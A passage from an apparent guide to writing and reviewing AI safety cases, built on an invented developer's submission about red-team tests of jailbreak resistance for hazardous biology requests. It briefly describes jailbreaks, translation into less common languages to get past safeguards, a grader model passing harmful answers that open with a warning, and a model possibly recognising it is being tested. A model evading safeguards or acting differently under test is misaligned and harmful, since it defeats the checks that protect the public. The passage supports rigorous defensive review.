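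The second of these is the reason to release checkpoint 41 rather than 44. The invented submission includes nothing on the fourth, so the reviewer should ask whether the model might have recognised that it was being tested. The case by Clymer and colleagues also relies on expert judgement for many of its claims, and they warn that its risk estimates would be highly uncertain in practice.

### The gap register

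| No. | Gap and status | Effect on the conclusion | Interim measure | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoint 44. Not tested. | The bound of 0.5% does not apply to it. | Customers get checkpoint 41 only. | Head of testing | 15 May |
| 2 | Languages other than English. Not tested. | One weak language would defeat the safeguards for anyone with a translation tool. | The service rejects requests in other languages. Test due by 24 April. | Head of filters | 30 June |
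| 3 | Missed removals. Tested and failed: 9 of 40 took over 24 hours. | Removal can't support the claim. | Automatic suspension after five blocked requests. Test due by 24 April. | Head of accounts | 31 May |
| 4 | Time before an alert, and new accounts opened after a removal. Not tested. | An offender may go unnoticed, or return. | Each organisation must approve its own users. | Head of accounts | 31 May |

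To partly address the first gap, the developer could replay the 600 saved attempts on checkpoint 44 in an afternoon. That would reveal any obvious decline, but it can't replace a new test, because the contractors adapted their wording to checkpoint 41's replies and would have adapted differently to checkpoint 44's.

Some evidence suggests that the second gap is serious. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on government AI institutes' tests of two openly available models in ten languages. Overall, results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The models performed worst on jailbreaks, messages designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these. The figures come from a single run on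 other models, so the developer can't use them to predict how its own model will perform, but they make it unreasonable to assume that the English result carries over.

Attackers also have some reason to try other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites earlier research in which translating requests into less widely used languages got them past GPT-4's safeguards.

The language test will need native speakers. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations weren't good enough, and that grades from the model they used as a grader differed from human grades on 18.9% of the Japanese responses. The most common reason was that the model often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway.

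For the fourth gap, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately from the other safeguards. One team attacks the model, and another tries to get new accounts after a ban. If a banned user needs ten minutes to open another account, the ban delays an attacker by ten minutes, however quickly staff imposed it.

### Commitments

The developer then turns the gaps into promises that the regulator can check:

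| What the developer will send | Due | Limit until then | If the result is late or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of 600 new attempts on checkpoint 44, using 200 methods. To pass, none may succeed. | 15 May | Checkpoint 41 only | Checkpoint 44 stays unreleased. |
| Results of tests in the ten languages customers use most, graded by native speakers | 30 June | English only | Each untested or failed language stays blocked. |
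| Results of 40 new removal drills, timed from the first hazardous request, and of attempts to open new accounts | 31 May | 200 organisations | No new customers |
| A test of the second filter together with the first | 15 September | No public release | The developer can't apply for public release. |

The approval expires on 31 July unless the regulator renews it, so if everyone forgets about these promises, the service closes.

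The developer also needs a plan in case someone gets past the filter, so it promises to block the method within 48 hours or shut down the service. Clymer and colleagues allow their imaginary developer a month. In their simulation, the risk exceeds the limit three months after a jailbreak that works on everything appears, because a novice would need a long time to use the answers. A month would be far too slow if someone could cause the harm within days. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before release, which would give the developer a measured result to report alongside its 48-hour promise.

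### The paragraph rewritten

> In March, 12 contractors made 600 attempts, all in English, to get hazardous biology instructions from checkpoint 41. None succeeded. If the attempts were independent, fewer than about 0.5% of similar attempts would succeed, but the contractors used only 40 basic methods, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. We have not tested checkpoint 44 or any other language. Until we have, we will offer only checkpoint 41, in English, to 200 organisations whose identity we have verified. In 9 of 40 drills, staff missed our target of removing the account within 24 hours of an alert, so we do not rely on removals to prevent misuse. We plan to add a second filter by 15 September, but we do not rely on that either.

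This version is much longer than the original, but it contains every fact that could change the regulator's decision.

### Five questions for the reviewer

A reviewer who had received only the original sentence could have uncovered most of these problems with five questions.

1. **Which version did you test, and which will customers use?** *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether the two are identical and, if they aren't, to estimate the difference in capability. For a safeguard, the reviewer should also ask about the difference in refusals.
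2. **How many different things did the testers try?** The answer here is 40, not 600.
3. **Who decided that an attempt had failed?** The reviewer should read some of the responses, starting with those that begin with a warning and then continue.
4. **What could an attacker do that your testers didn't?** In this case, an attacker could write in another language, open a new account or copy a method from the internet.
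5. **What happens if you send us nothing more?** If the answer is that the release continues as planned, the developer's promises give the public little protection.

### If two attempts succeed on checkpoint 44

Suppose the regulator approves the limited release, and the developer reports in May that 2 of the 600 new attempts on checkpoint 44 succeeded. The decision then depends on the result as follows:

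| | No successes in 600 | Two successes in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 0% | 0.33% |
| Upper bound, if the attempts are independent | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Successes per 10,000 attempts | Up to 50 | About 33, and up to 105 |
| Checkpoint 44 | Replaces checkpoint 41 in the limited release | Stays unreleased |
| Checkpoint 41 | The developer withdraws it | Stays in use only if neither successful method works on it |
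| Public release | Still needs the language tests and the second filter | Also needs a fix and a new clean test |

The developer might object that the difference between the checkpoints could be luck, and it would be right. If the checkpoints were equally secure and exactly two of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, both successes would fall in the second test about a quarter of the time. But the burden of proof is on the developer, and it agreed to a rule that allowed no successful attempts.

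The two successes matter more than the percentage. The developer should repeat each of them 100 times. If one works 60 times, anyone who learns it can get past the safeguards within a few tries, and 0.33% badly understates the danger. If each works only once or twice, an attacker would probably trigger the automatic suspension before succeeding.

The developer should also try both methods on checkpoint 41 the same day. The contractors used new methods in May, so they may have found a weakness that checkpoint 41 has had all along. If either method works, the 48-hour promise applies to a service that customers are already using.

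After fixing the problem, the developer can't remove the two successes from the count and report zero. The fix changed the safeguards, so the developer needs 600 new attempts.

The rule is strict. A model with a true success rate of only 0.05% would fail it about 26% of the time. Two successes in about 1,260 attempts also give a bound of 0.5%, so a developer worried about bad luck could have proposed a larger test, but only before testing began.

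### A one-page checklist

Two items in the table come from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which asks developers to report how much time they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

| | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The request | State the version, users, languages and dates you want approved. | Ask whether the evidence supports a narrower request. |
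| Statements | Split each sentence, label each part, and delete words such as "robust". | Pick the three most confident sentences and ask for the records. |
| Version | Name the version tested and the version for release, and list every change between them. | Don't accept an old result for a new version without a test or an argument. |
| Test | Report the attempts, methods, hours, languages, active safeguards and grading. | Read some of the raw responses. |
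| Clean result | Give the upper bound and the assumptions behind it. | Multiply the bound by the number of attempts expected in real use. |
| Argument | List what the claim relies on, and what it doesn't. | Assume that each support is false in turn, and see whether the claim survives. |
| Gaps | Give each gap a status, effect, interim measure, owner and date. | Find the gap most likely to reverse the decision. |
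| Promises | Say what you will deliver and when, and what happens if the result is late or bad. | Check that people are protected if everyone forgets. |
| Disagreement | Record who disagreed about the results, and how long staff had to consider them. | Ask to speak to someone who disagreed. |
| Summary | Put failures and untested conditions beside the successes. | Compare the summary with both registers before deciding. |
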